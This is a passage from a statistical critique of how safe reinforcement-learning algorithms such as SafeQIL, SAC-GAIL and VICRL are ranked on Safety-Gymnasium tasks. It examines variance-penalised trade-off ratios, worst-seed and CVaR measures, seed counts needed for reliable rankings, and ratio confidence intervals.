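Suppose three agents each have a cost of 30. The mean is 30, the standard deviation is zero, and the pessimistic cost is 30. If one agent becomes perfectly safe, the costs are 30, 30 and 0. The mean falls to 20, but the standard deviation rises to 17.3. The pessimistic cost therefore rises to 37.3, which lowers the algorithm's score even though one agent became much safer and the other two did not change.

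More seeds do not remove the problem. If nine agents have a cost of 30 and one has a cost of 0, the pessimistic cost is 36.5. With three seeds, a small reduction in one agent's cost raises the bound if that cost is already more than two-thirds of a standard deviation below the mean. For SafeQIL on SafetyCarButton1, this applies if the best agent's cost was below about 21.

The standard deviation squares each deviation, so an unusually good agent increases it just as an unusually bad one does. Two robot-arm tasks from Li and colleagues show the difference. The first is pushing an object to a goal, and the second is the door task.

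| Task and algorithm | Rewards of the three agents | Mean | σ | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, original | 4.7, 4.8, 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Push, rewritten | 240, 776, 4,459 | 1,825 | 1,875 | −50 |
| Door, original | 1,652, 3,445, 3,621 | 2,906 | 890 | 2,016 |
| Door, rewritten | 381, 4,437, 4,482 | 3,100 | 1,923 | 1,177 |

In both tasks, the rewritten algorithm has the higher mean and the lower pessimistic reward. In the door task, its pessimistic reward correctly reflects a bad agent. In the push task, its worst agent earned more than 40 times as much as the original algorithm's best agent, but the original has the higher pessimistic reward because all three of its agents failed in the same way.

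Economists raise this objection about investors who weigh mean return against variance, because such an investor can reject one asset for another that never pays more. Any ranking of safety algorithms should at least respect dominance, meaning that an algorithm should not rank below another that it always matches or beats. The ordinary trade-off ratio respects dominance when both algorithms reduce cost and lose reward. The pessimistic ratio respects dominance between the bounds, but not between the agents those bounds describe.

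One defense of the penalty is that unpredictability is itself a drawback, because a buyer wants to know what a training run will produce. That is a fair reason to prefer 30, 30 and 30 to 0, 30 and 60, but not to 30, 30 and 0, where the only uncertainty is whether the agent will be better than expected.

### Reporting the worst seed

The simplest alternative is to report the worst agent's result. This measure respects dominance, because making an agent safer cannot raise the highest cost among the agents, and it needs no estimate of σ. The table compares it with the pessimistic cost, and the last two rows use the two extreme reconstructions of SafeQIL's results.

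| Costs of the three agents | Mean | Pessimistic cost | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30, 30, 0 | 20 | 37.3 | 30 |
| 28, 28, 154 | 70 | 143 | 154 |
| 0, 65, 146 | 70 | 143 | 146 |

A new agent is also about as likely to stay within the worst cost of three agents as within the pessimistic bound. If a fourth training run is no different in kind from the first three, it has a one in four chance of producing the worst agent of the four, so it has a 75 per cent chance of staying within the worst cost of the first three, whatever the distribution. Its chance of staying within the pessimistic bound, the mean plus one standard deviation, is 76 per cent, but only if the costs are normally distributed.

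The drawback is that the worst result depends on how many agents someone trains. For the same algorithm, the worst of ten seeds will usually be worse than the worst of three, so a comparison has to use equal numbers of seeds. The measure also depends on only one agent's result, so one failed run can decide a ranking. Reporting the results for all seeds lets readers see the failed run alongside the others.

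### Measuring the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, applies the same idea to a larger group of bad outcomes. It is the average of the worst share ε of outcomes. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, define it for a cost Z as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon[Z]=\frac1\epsilon\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1}F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where F⁻¹(τ) is the cost that a share τ of the outcomes do not exceed. With ε = 0.1, the formula averages the worst tenth. With ε = 1, it gives the ordinary mean. Lowering any one cost can never raise the CVaR, so it doesn't have the flaw of the pessimistic bound.

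The outcomes can be episodes, which brings in the information that averages over episodes remove. Three invented agents have the same mean cost and would all meet a cost limit of 25:

| Costs per episode | Mean | Worst half | Worst tenth | Episodes without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 every time | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 0 and 40 in turn | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 200 in every tenth episode, otherwise 0 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 90% |

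The choice of ε matters because the worst half separates the first agent from the other two, but only the worst tenth shows how bad the third agent's failures are. The third agent ranks first on Wagner and colleagues' safety probability, which is the share of episodes without cost.

A limit on average cost only weakly limits the tail. For costs that cannot be negative, Keswani and colleagues prove that CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, is at most the mean divided by ε. An agent with an average cost of 25 could therefore average up to 50 over its worst half, and up to 250 over its worst tenth.

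Their algorithm, SL-SAC, uses CVaR during training. One network estimates the whole distribution of future cost, and the policy receives a penalty based on the worst half of that distribution. The penalty adjusts as in PPO-Lagrangian, except that SL-SAC compares the limit with the average cost of the worst half of recent episodes. Using these recorded costs helps prevent the penalty from staying too low when the network underestimates future cost.

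In tests with ε from 0.2 to 1, smaller values gave lower average costs during training, and rewards stayed competitive. With ε = 1, costs often fluctuated around or above the limit. Very small values can make the CVaR estimate less accurate, because the bound on its error grows in proportion to 1/√ε. For the same error in the estimated distribution, the bound is about seven times as large for the worst 1% of outcomes as for the worst 50%.

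The study's main results table nevertheless gives means with a spread that is hard to interpret. The text describes the spread as the standard error over five seeds, but SL-SAC's cost on a swimming task is 2.40 ± 7.00. Five non-negative averages with a mean of 2.40 can have a standard error of at most 2.40 and a standard deviation of at most 5.4, so the 7.00 must measure something else, perhaps including variation between episodes. Anyone who built a pessimistic bound from that table would not know what the bound covered.

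Papadopoulos and Vouros's design would allow a tail measure, such as CVaR, without more training. Three agents with 40 evaluation episodes each give 120 episode costs, and the worst tenth contains 12 of them. Computing CVaR separately for each agent would be better, since pooling could hide that all 12 came from the same agent.

### How often and how badly

For hard safety limits, such as a ceiling that a drone must not touch, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, report how often an agent breaks the limit and by how much. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested every agent in 1,000 episodes. In one task, a vehicle had to follow a winding path that left the permitted lane, so it had to depart from the path to stay safe. Three of the eight methods did as follows:

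| Method | Safe episodes, all seeds | Safe episodes, middle half of seeds | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.03 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% | 76.94 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 0 m |

CPO was safe more than twice as often as SAC-Lag, but at its worst it left the lane by 77 metres, compared with one metre for SAC-Lag. CPO would therefore rank above SAC-Lag by frequency but below it by severity. Neither the mean nor the pessimistic bound of a single cost score would show why the order changes.

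The middle column is an interquartile mean, which averages the seeds that remain after dropping the best and worst quarters. It is useful for describing a typical agent because one extreme result cannot move it far, but in a safety test the worst quarter may matter most. Dropping both quarters raises CPO's figure from 64.2 to 73.7 per cent. In a second task, where a drone flew a loop under a ceiling, the figure rises from 70.0 to 83.3 per cent.

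The largest violation can also show that a failure was trivial. SAC with a heavy penalty for violations was safe in 99.9 per cent of the drone episodes, and it never passed the ceiling by more than 4 millimetres. But the largest violation depends on how many episodes are tested. If an agent fails in one episode in 1,000, a test of 120 episodes has only an 11 per cent chance of including a failure, while a test of 10,000 is almost certain to include one.

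PS2-RL, the study's own method, changes any action that would leave the robot without a safe way back to a small region where a simple controller can hold it. Besides testing the method, Yun and colleagues prove that it keeps the robot within its limits from every permitted starting point, provided that their model of the robot's motion is correct and the robot checks its actions often enough. Under those conditions, the guarantee covers every episode and seed, which no multiple of a sample standard deviation can do.

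## How often does the variance penalty change the ranking?

Papadopoulos and Vouros computed both the trade-off ratio and the pessimistic ratio in ten settings. Four of these are the tasks described above, with 40 recorded human runs each. The other six repeat SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyCarPush2 with 80, 160 and 320 runs. All ten use the same five algorithms and the same SAC baseline.

| Task | Recordings | Highest ratio from means | Highest pessimistic ratio | Valid algorithms, before and after |
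|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 40 | SafeQIL, 0.38 | SafeQIL, 0.32 | 3, 1 |
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 80 | ICRL (setting 7), 0.46 | **SafeQIL, 0.25** | 4, 3 |
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 160 | ICRL (setting 7), 0.69 | ICRL (setting 7), 0.59 | 3, 2 |
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 320 | SAC-GAIL, 0.24 | none valid | 3, 0 |
| SafetyPointCircle2 | 40 | VICRL, 1.78 | VICRL, 1.76 | 5, 5 |
| SafetyCarButton1 | 40 | SAC-GAIL, 0.68 | **SafeQIL, 0.39** | 5, 4 |
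| SafetyCarPush2 | 40 | SAC-GAIL, 1.30 | SAC-GAIL, 0.58 | 5, 5 |
| SafetyCarPush2 | 80 | SAC-GAIL, 0.74 | SAC-GAIL, 0.53 | 5, 5 |
| SafetyCarPush2 | 160 | VICRL, 0.53 | **SAC-GAIL and SafeQIL, 0.12** | 5, 3 |
| SafetyCarPush2 | 320 | SAC-GAIL, 1.71 | SAC-GAIL, 1.00 | 5, 5 |

The variance penalty changes the leader in three settings, shown in bold, and leaves it the same in six. In the tenth, SafetyPointGoal1 with 320 recordings, every algorithm's pessimistic cost is above SAC's, so none receives a ratio. Across all ten settings, 43 of the 50 results are valid when calculated from means, and the penalty makes 10 of those 43 invalid.

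The order changes less among the algorithms that stay valid. They form 53 pairs within the ten settings, and the penalty reverses the order of 6 pairs.

An algorithm that fails consistently can also keep its lead under the penalty. On SafetyPointGoal1 with 160 recordings, ICRL with setting 7 ranks first on means, although it did not learn the task and does worse than an idle robot. The penalty widens its lead over SafeQIL because ICRL's three agents differ little, while SafeQIL's cost varied more. ICRL's ratio falls only from 0.69 to 0.59, while SafeQIL's falls from 0.52 to 0.19.

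### The reversal on SafetyCarButton1

Among the four main tasks, the leader changes only in SafetyCarButton1. SAC-GAIL leads 0.68 to 0.64 on means, but SafeQIL leads 0.39 to 0.34 after the variance penalty. The next table gives the differences from SAC in units of cost and reward.

| | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Cost removed, from means | 229.16 | 201.12 |
| Cost removed, from pessimistic bounds | 176.81 | 140.19 |
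| Reward lost, from means | 23.30 | 19.35 |
| Reward lost, from pessimistic bounds | 22.85 | 20.57 |

The penalty reduces SafeQIL's cost reduction by 23 per cent and SAC-GAIL's by 30 per cent. It increases SAC-GAIL's loss of reward by 1.22 points but decreases SafeQIL's by 0.45. SafeQIL's loss shrinks because the reward of the baseline, SAC, varies slightly more than SafeQIL's, so the penalty lowers SAC's reward more.

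The cost penalty or the reward penalty alone would reverse the order. SafeQIL would lead 0.46 to 0.44 with only the cost penalty and 0.54 to 0.52 with only the reward penalty.

The reversal depends on the two algorithms having different standard deviations. SafeQIL's are 72.96 for cost and 3.05 for reward, and SAC-GAIL's are 81.54 and 4.72. If SAC-GAIL had the same standard deviations as SafeQIL, it would stay just ahead, 0.393 to 0.387. Three seeds are too few to show that the underlying cost standard deviations differ, so the reversal is weak evidence that SafeQIL is more stable.

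### How large must the penalty be?

The pessimistic bounds add or subtract exactly one standard deviation, but nothing in the argument for caution requires that number. Replacing σ with kσ turns the size of the penalty into a choice. With k = 0 the formula gives the ordinary ratio, and with k = 1 it gives the pessimistic ratio. In general,

$$\rho_k=\frac{R_B-k\sigma_R^B}{C_B+k\sigma_C^B}\times\frac{(C_B-C_A)+k(\sigma_C^B-\sigma_C^A)}{(R_B-R_A)+k(\sigma_R^A-\sigma_R^B)}.$$

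As in the ordinary ratio, the first fraction is the same for every algorithm and cannot affect the order. SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL therefore tie on SafetyCarButton1 when

$$\frac{229.16-52.35k}{23.30-0.45k}=\frac{201.12-60.93k}{19.35+1.22k},$$

which gives k ≈ 0.34. About a third of the authors' penalty is enough to put SafeQIL first. A larger penalty eventually gives a third leader:

| k | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL | VICRL |
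|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | **0.68** | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | **0.50** | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 1 | **0.39** | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 2 | **0.20** | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.02 | **0.11** |

VICRL has by far the lowest pessimistic cost on this task, 58.01, compared with 143.07 for SafeQIL and 179.69 for SAC-GAIL. It still ranks third at k = 1 because its reward falls so far. Its mean reward is −14.12 and its pessimistic reward is −24.95, which puts its reward drop at 256 per cent.

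Above k ≈ 2.1, VICRL ranks first because its cost varies far less than SafeQIL's. With three seeds, a bound that covers a new agent 95 per cent of the time needs k ≈ 3.4. A reader who wanted that much caution would therefore rank VICRL first, although Papadopoulos and Vouros describe its performance with the car as a complete collapse.

The other ranking changes happen at very different values of k. On SafetyPointGoal1 with 80 recordings, ICRL leads SafeQIL by only 0.459 to 0.452 when only means are compared. A penalty of k ≈ 0.035 is enough to reverse the order because the lead is small and ICRL's cost varies widely (22.16 ± 21.68).

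On SafetyCarPush2 with 160 recordings, VICRL leads until k reaches 0.92, SAC-GAIL leads from there until k reaches 1.03, and SafeQIL leads after that. The authors chose k = 1, which falls inside the short interval where SAC-GAIL leads, and there it beats the runner-up by only 0.1208 to 0.1202. On SafetyPointGoal1 with 320 recordings, SAC-GAIL stays valid and in the lead until k reaches 0.96.

These last two results are so close to k = 1 that they could depend on the formula for the standard deviation. If the published standard deviations use S − 1 as the divisor, switching to S with three seeds would have the same effect as lowering k from 1 to 0.82. VICRL and SAC-GAIL would then keep their leads, and every setting would have a valid algorithm. The leader would change in two settings instead of three, and those two would be SafetyCarButton1 and SafetyPointGoal1 with 80 recordings.

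### Why some ratios fall more than others

Variation in cost has its largest effect when it makes an algorithm invalid, which happens when the standard deviation of the algorithm's cost exceeds SAC's by more than the algorithm reduced cost. On SafetyPointGoal1 with 40 recordings, SAC-GAIL reduced cost by 4.35, but its standard deviation was 16.39 higher than SAC's. On SafetyCarButton1, ICRL with setting 2 reduced cost by 77.26, but its standard deviation was 153.00 higher.

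Seven of the ten results that become invalid come from SafetyPointGoal1. SAC's cost on that task is only 49.15, so a little variation is enough to push most algorithms' pessimistic cost above SAC's. On SafetyPointCircle2, every algorithm reduced cost by more than 200 units, and no result becomes invalid.

Variation in reward lowers the ratio by making the reward drop larger. ICRL with setting 2 on SafetyPointCircle2 shows this effect clearly because its cost hardly varies between seeds, while its reward is 28.36 ± 17.37. The variance penalty reduces its cost drop only from 54.6 to 53.5 per cent but raises its reward drop from 51.8 to 81.1 per cent, so its ratio falls from 1.06 to 0.66.

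The same variation in reward matters much more when the baseline's reward is close to zero. SAC's reward on SafetyCarPush2 was only 1.50, compared with 7.46 for the human demonstrator. It evidently learned little about pushing the box, even though Safety-Gymnasium adjusts the box to make it easier for the car to push and gives a bonus each time the box reaches the goal.

SAC-GAIL's reward on this task is 0.76 ± 0.92. Subtracting 0.92 points raises its reward drop from 49.3 to 110.7 per cent, which cuts its ratio from 1.30 to 0.58 even though its cost drop barely changes. On SafetyPointGoal1, subtracting 0.92 points would add only about 3 percentage points to the reward drop.

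The algorithms' rewards are so close to SAC's that a standard deviation of half a point can change their order. Dividing by a small baseline reward does not reorder them, because it affects them all equally. On SafetyCarPush2, ICRL with setting 7 lost 0.35 points of reward, which gives it the second-highest ratio on means, 1.16. After the penalty, its loss is 0.83 points and its cost drop is less than half as large. Its ratio falls to 0.23, and SafeQIL moves into second place with 0.37.

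A small loss of reward also makes the ratio more sensitive to cost, because any change in the cost drop is divided by a small number. VICRL on SafetyCarPush2 with 160 recordings is affected by both kinds of variation. The penalty lowers its cost drop from 40.6 to 13.9 per cent and raises its reward drop from 76.0 to 129.5 per cent, so its ratio falls from 0.53 to 0.11 and it moves from first place to third.

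The variance penalty barely changes VICRL's ratio on SafetyPointCircle2, where its reward is 26.29 ± 0.69 and its cost is 5.49 ± 0.81. The ratio falls from 1.78 to 1.76, while SafeQIL's falls from 1.71 to 1.50, so VICRL's lead grows from 0.07 to 0.26. VICRL would still rank first if either of its standard deviations were nine times as large. All five algorithms rank in the same order on this task with or without the penalty.

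Other studies also find that some tasks produce more variation than others. Tomilin and colleagues tested eight algorithms on their own versions of the tasks. With ten seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for final scores extended about 5 per cent either side of the mean on Point Goal and Point Circle, and about 30 per cent on Point Push. These figures are averages over the algorithms and over reward and cost.

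Results on SafetyCarButton1 are noisy for other algorithms too. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of a reinforcement learning software library, gives results for 16 safety algorithms on this task, all trained with a cost limit of 25. For five of them, the spread in cost is larger than the mean, as it is for SafeQIL. PPOLag, for example, has a cost of 55.5 ± 89.64. These spreads may include variation between evaluation runs as well as between seeds. Fourteen of the 16 have mean rewards between −2.06 and 1.49, so algorithms that receive the cost signal also make little progress on this task.

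### More recordings, lower pessimistic ratios

Papadopoulos and Vouros expected more demonstrations to help, but report that results generally got worse. For SafeQIL on SafetyPointGoal1, whether this is true depends on the ratio:

| Recordings | Reward | Cost | Ratio from means | Pessimistic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 80 | 3.17 ± 0.95 | 29.50 ± 9.95 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
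| 160 | 11.30 ± 1.95 | 34.14 ± 10.66 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 320 | 6.64 ± 6.76 | 43.91 ± 8.40 | 0.14 | invalid |

When the number of recordings increases from 40 to 160, the ratio computed from means rises but the pessimistic ratio falls. The version with 160 recordings has more than twice the mean reward of the version with 40, at a very slightly lower mean cost. Its pessimistic ratio is lower because its cost varies about four times as much.

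This downward trend depends heavily on the small standard deviation with 40 recordings, 2.71, which is an unreliable estimate because it comes from only three seeds. If that standard deviation had been 10.66, as it was with 160 recordings, the pessimistic ratio with 40 recordings would have been 0.14, and adding recordings would have appeared to help.

With 320 recordings, SafeQIL's pessimistic cost is 52.31, just above SAC's 51.36. The authors attribute this to a larger variance in reward, but the cost bound does not depend on reward. The cause is a higher mean cost, since the standard deviation of cost was lower than with 160 recordings.

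On SafetyCarPush2, SafeQIL's cost falls from 87.22 with 40 recordings to 75.96 with 80, then rises to 110.35 and 121.75 as more are added. The authors describe its cost bound as weakening progressively with more data, which overlooks the initial improvement. SAC-GAIL's ratio on the same task falls to 0.28 with 160 recordings, then rises to its highest value, 1.71, with 320. Its cost at that point is 124.97, well above the 87.97 it had with 40 recordings, while its reward rose from 0.76 to 1.07. With a baseline of 1.50, even this 0.31-point gain was enough to outweigh 37 extra units of cost.

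Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the human demonstrator caused the decline. They collected the recordings over several days, and a person's driving style changes, so the larger sets may contain different actions for nearly identical situations. An algorithm that uses only the current situation cannot determine which style to follow. Papadopoulos and Vouros propose giving the networks a memory of earlier steps so that they can identify the style in use.

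The demonstrator's scores support the idea that the driving changed. On SafetyCarPush2, the average reward in the recordings rises from 7.46 for the first 40 to 8.59 for 160 and 8.96 for all 320. If the largest set contains the smaller ones, the last 160 recordings must average about 9.3, roughly a quarter more than the first 40. The demonstrator's improvement makes the algorithms' worse results more surprising.

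Training settings are another possible explanation, because the weight of one term in VICRL's constraint learning was retuned for each number of recordings. On SafetyPointGoal1, VICRL's cost was 62.97 with 40 recordings, 32.99 with 80 and 62.90 with 160. The corresponding weights were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, so the low cost coincides with the low weight. Separating the effect of the data from that of the weight would require running the same weight on every set of recordings.

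### Is SafeQIL the most reliable algorithm?

The authors conclude from the pessimistic ratios that SafeQIL is the most reliable choice on SafetyCarButton1 and "the most generalizable and robust solution" overall. Their argument is that each competitor fails badly somewhere. SAC-GAIL is invalid on SafetyPointGoal1, for example, and VICRL's pessimistic ratio on SafetyCarPush2 is only 0.04. SafeQIL ranks first or second on all four main tasks after the penalty. The counts for all ten settings are:

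| Algorithm | Valid on means | Valid after the penalty | Leads on means | Leads after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| SAC-GAIL | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| ICRL, setting 7 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| VICRL | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| ICRL, setting 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

SafeQIL stays valid more often than any other algorithm, and it gains most from the penalty. In five of the six pairs that change order, SafeQIL overtakes a competitor, and no algorithm that stays valid overtakes SafeQIL. This supports the authors' reading, but six of the ten settings reuse two of the tasks, so the counts overstate the independent evidence.

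SAC-GAIL still leads in more settings, four to three. All four of its leads are on SafetyCarPush2, and one is the near-tie. On SafetyPointGoal1, it is invalid after the penalty for every number of recordings. A user who cares about the worst task therefore has a reason to prefer SafeQIL, but a user whose task is pushing a box does not.

The authors also say SafeQIL has consistently tighter cost bounds than SAC-GAIL. Its pessimistic cost is lower in nine of the ten settings, but its mean cost is lower in the same nine, so the penalty doesn't change this comparison. SafeQIL's cost has the smaller standard deviation in only six settings, and on SafetyCarPush2 with 40 recordings it varies almost three times as much as SAC-GAIL's. SafeQIL has better bounds mainly because its mean cost is lower, not because its training is more repeatable.

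SafeQIL's lower cost comes partly from doing little of the task. Its mean reward is negative in five of the ten settings (SafetyCarButton1 and all four versions of SafetyCarPush2), where a car that stayed still would earn more.

The penalty also makes a parked robot look better by comparison. If the robot incurs no cost, its results never vary, so its pessimistic ratio stays at 1 while the trained agents' ratios fall. A parked robot would rank first in seven of the ten settings when the ratios use means alone, and in nine after the penalty. SAC-GAIL is just behind it, at 0.997, on SafetyCarPush2 with 320 recordings. The exception is SafetyPointCircle2, where VICRL and SafeQIL still have ratios above 1.

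## How many seeds does a ranking need?

On SafetyCarButton1, SAC-GAIL leads SafeQIL by 0.04 when the ratio uses means, and SafeQIL leads by 0.05 after the variance penalty. Either lead could be due to chance, because each algorithm has only three trained agents. To judge that, we need the standard error of the ratio, not the standard deviation used in the pessimistic bounds.

### Instability and uncertainty

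Training more agents gives a better estimate of the standard deviation σ but doesn't make σ itself smaller. The standard error describes how far the average of S agents is likely to be from the average of all the agents the algorithm could produce:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt S}.$$

If the true standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost on SafetyCarButton1 is 72.96, the two quantities behave as follows:

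| Seeds | Standard deviation | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 42 |
| 10 | 73 | 23 |
| 100 | 73 | 7 |

Someone who will train and deploy a single agent needs the standard deviation, but finding out which algorithm has the lower average cost requires the standard error. The pessimistic bounds use the standard deviation, so they penalize instability no matter how many seeds are run.

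The choice of penalty can decide a ranking. Putting the standard error into the bounds sets the penalty size k to 1/√S, where S is the number of seeds. On SafetyCarButton1, SafeQIL overtakes SAC-GAIL at k ≈ 0.34. SafeQIL therefore leads with three seeds (k = 0.58), but SAC-GAIL would lead with nine (k = 0.33) if the means and standard deviations stayed the same. Under the paper's penalty, SafeQIL would lead with any number of seeds.

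### The standard error of the trade-off ratio

The ratio depends on four means, and each has its own standard error. Error propagation combines them. It works out how much ρ moves when each mean moves slightly, then adds the squared effects. Writing s for the standard error of each mean, the result is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\rho)\approx|\rho|\sqrt{\frac{s_{C_A}^2+\left(\frac{C_A}{C_B}\right)^2 s_{C_B}^2}{(C_B-C_A)^2}+\frac{s_{R_A}^2+\left(\frac{R_A}{R_B}\right)^2 s_{R_B}^2}{(R_B-R_A)^2}}.$$

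The first fraction is the squared relative error of the cost drop, and the second is that of the reward drop. For SafeQIL on SafetyCarButton1, the relative errors are 18 and 8 per cent:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\rho)\approx0.64\times\sqrt{0.184^2+0.077^2}=0.13.$$

For SAC-GAIL they are 23 and 14 per cent, which gives a standard error of 0.19. The two ratios are therefore 0.64 ± 0.13 and 0.68 ± 0.19, where ± now gives the standard error. The gap between them is 0.036 before rounding, with a standard error of about 0.22, six times the gap.

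This calculation assumes that errors in reward and cost are independent, which may be wrong. If reckless agents earn more reward and incur more cost, the two errors partly cancel in the ratio. The standard error of the gap would fall to 0.09 if the correlation were perfectly positive for both algorithms, and rise to 0.30 if it were perfectly negative. Papadopoulos and Vouros do not report the correlation, so the standard error of 0.22 is a middle estimate, but the gap is well within the noise in every case.

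The second assumption is that the estimates are roughly normal, which is hard to justify with three seeds. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate when there are many seeds, but the usual multiplier for three is 4.30 because the standard deviation is so uncertain. With that multiplier, SafeQIL's interval runs from 0.09 to 1.19, so its trade-off could be anything from nearly worthless to better than an idle robot's.

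### From a standard error to a number of seeds

A power calculation turns this around and gives the number of seeds needed to detect a gap of a given size. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained the method for deep reinforcement learning. If δ is the true gap and τ² is the variance of the gap with one seed per algorithm, then the number of seeds per algorithm is

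$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\tau^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size δ. For SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL, τ² is three times the squared standard error found above, so

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times3\times0.225^2}{0.0364^2}\approx900.$$

Resolving a gap this small would take roughly 900 seeds per algorithm, or about 160 or 1,640 at the two extreme correlations. The next table repeats the calculation for the two highest ratios on three of the four tasks. SafetyCarPush2 needs a different method, described below.

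| Task | First and second | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Seeds per algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | SafeQIL, ICRL (setting 7) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 65 |
| SafetyPointCircle2 | VICRL, SafeQIL | 0.07 | 0.13 | 85 |
| SafetyCarButton1 | SAC-GAIL, SafeQIL | 0.04 | 0.22 | 900 |

Even SafeQIL's large lead over ICRL on SafetyPointGoal1 is smaller than the standard error of that lead. SafeQIL's ratio is fairly precise, at 0.38 ± 0.05. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from ICRL, whose cost of 42.80 ± 35.43 gives a ratio of 0.13 ± 0.41.

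These counts assume that the published gap is the true one. If the true gap is half as large, the ranking needs four times as many seeds. A comparison with three seeds per algorithm on SafetyCarButton1 could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.63, which is nearly as large as either ratio, and the normal approximation underestimates the gap required.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies the same formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. Verma warns that only the standard deviation between separate training runs belongs in the formula. Variation between checkpoints of one run, or between test questions, does not measure how much a new run would differ.

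Reducing the variation also helps, and can take less compute than training more agents. In one of Verma's comparisons, a setup with a third of the other's standard deviation needed about 7 seeds instead of 56.

### When the reward drop may be zero

Error propagation fails on SafetyCarPush2, where SAC has a reward of 1.50 and SAC-GAIL has 0.76 ± 0.92. The reward drop is 49 per cent with a standard error of 35 percentage points, so the true drop could easily be zero, or SAC-GAIL could have a higher reward than SAC. The formula still gives a ratio of 1.30 ± 0.94, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.53 to 3.13. But a reward drop of 10 per cent is also plausible, and it would give a ratio of 6.4, which is well outside that interval.

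Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that when a normally distributed denominator can come close to zero, the ratio can be arbitrarily large and its distribution has no mean or variance. Franz's simulations suggest using error propagation only if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator's value. On SafetyCarButton1, the standard error is 8 per cent of the denominator for SafeQIL and 14 per cent for SAC-GAIL, so error propagation is acceptable there apart from the small number of seeds. For SAC-GAIL on SafetyCarPush2 it is 72 per cent, which is well above the limit.

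The classic solution is Fieller's method, which dates from 1940. It tests every candidate value of the ratio separately. Let y be the estimated cost drop and x the estimated reward drop. If the true ratio is ρ₀, then y − ρ₀x should be zero apart from chance, and nothing has to be divided by x. As Franz gives it, the test statistic is

$$T(\rho_0)=\frac{y-\rho_0x}{\sqrt{s_y^2-2\rho_0s_{xy}+\rho_0^2s_x^2}},$$

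where s_x and s_y are standard errors and s_xy is the covariance of the two estimates. The confidence set contains every ρ₀ for which T lies between −t and t, with t = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence and many seeds.

Solving for ρ₀ gives a quadratic equation with three kinds of result. If x is clearly different from zero, the set is an ordinary interval. Otherwise, the set excludes either only a middle range of values or nothing.

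SAC-GAIL on SafetyCarPush2 falls into the second group. With t = 1.96 and no covariance, the set contains every ratio above 0.54 and every ratio below −3.19. Large positive ratios correspond to a tiny loss of reward, and large negative ones to a tiny gain. The set excludes the ratios in between because SAC-GAIL certainly removed a lot of cost. With t = 4.30, the multiplier for three seeds, the excluded range shrinks to −0.61 through 0.31.

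Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives a finite interval can be wrong far more often than its stated confidence level, so an unbounded set is not a defect of the method. Franz also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, because the confidence level then no longer holds for the reported ratios.

The result is easier to read as the inverse ratio, ΔR/ΔC, which is the break-even rate from earlier, or the percentage of reward given up for each 1 per cent of cost removed. For SAC-GAIL, the same set becomes a single interval from −0.31 to 1.87, with an estimate of 0.77. The interval has no break at zero, where SAC-GAIL matches SAC's reward, and it is finite because the cost drop on this task is far from zero. On SafetyPointGoal1, the reverse is true for ICRL with setting 7. Its reward drop is well established but its cost drop may be zero, so ρ has a finite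 interval and its inverse does not.

If SAC-GAIL's mean and standard deviation stayed the same, nine seeds would be enough to make its 95 per cent set an ordinary interval. About 14 would satisfy Franz's condition for error propagation.

Computing a ratio for each seed and averaging the ratios can give a result far from the ratio of the means. Suppose SAC-GAIL's three agents on SafetyCarPush2 had rewards of −0.30, 1.29 and 1.29, which match the published mean and standard deviation, and that each had the mean cost. Their ratios would be 0.53, 4.58 and 4.58, which average 3.2, while the ratio of the means is 1.30. Franz found that intervals built from averaged ratios can get less accurate as the sample grows, because the average converges to the wrong value.

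### Resampling whole seeds

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results. With ten trained agents, each bootstrap sample is ten draws from those agents with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Computing ρ for thousands of these samples shows how much it varies. This method requires neither a formula for the standard error nor an assumption about the correlation between reward and cost.

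The draws must take whole agents, so that each agent's reward stays paired with its cost. For example, the invented algorithm from the discussion of pessimistic bounds had agents with rewards of 5, 10 and 15 and costs of 10, 20 and 30, against a baseline with a reward of 20 and a cost of 50. Drawing whole agents gives ratios between 1.07 and 1.60, the same range as the individual agents' ratios. Drawing rewards and costs separately can pair the lowest reward with the highest cost, or the reverse, which widens the range to between 0.53 and 3.2.

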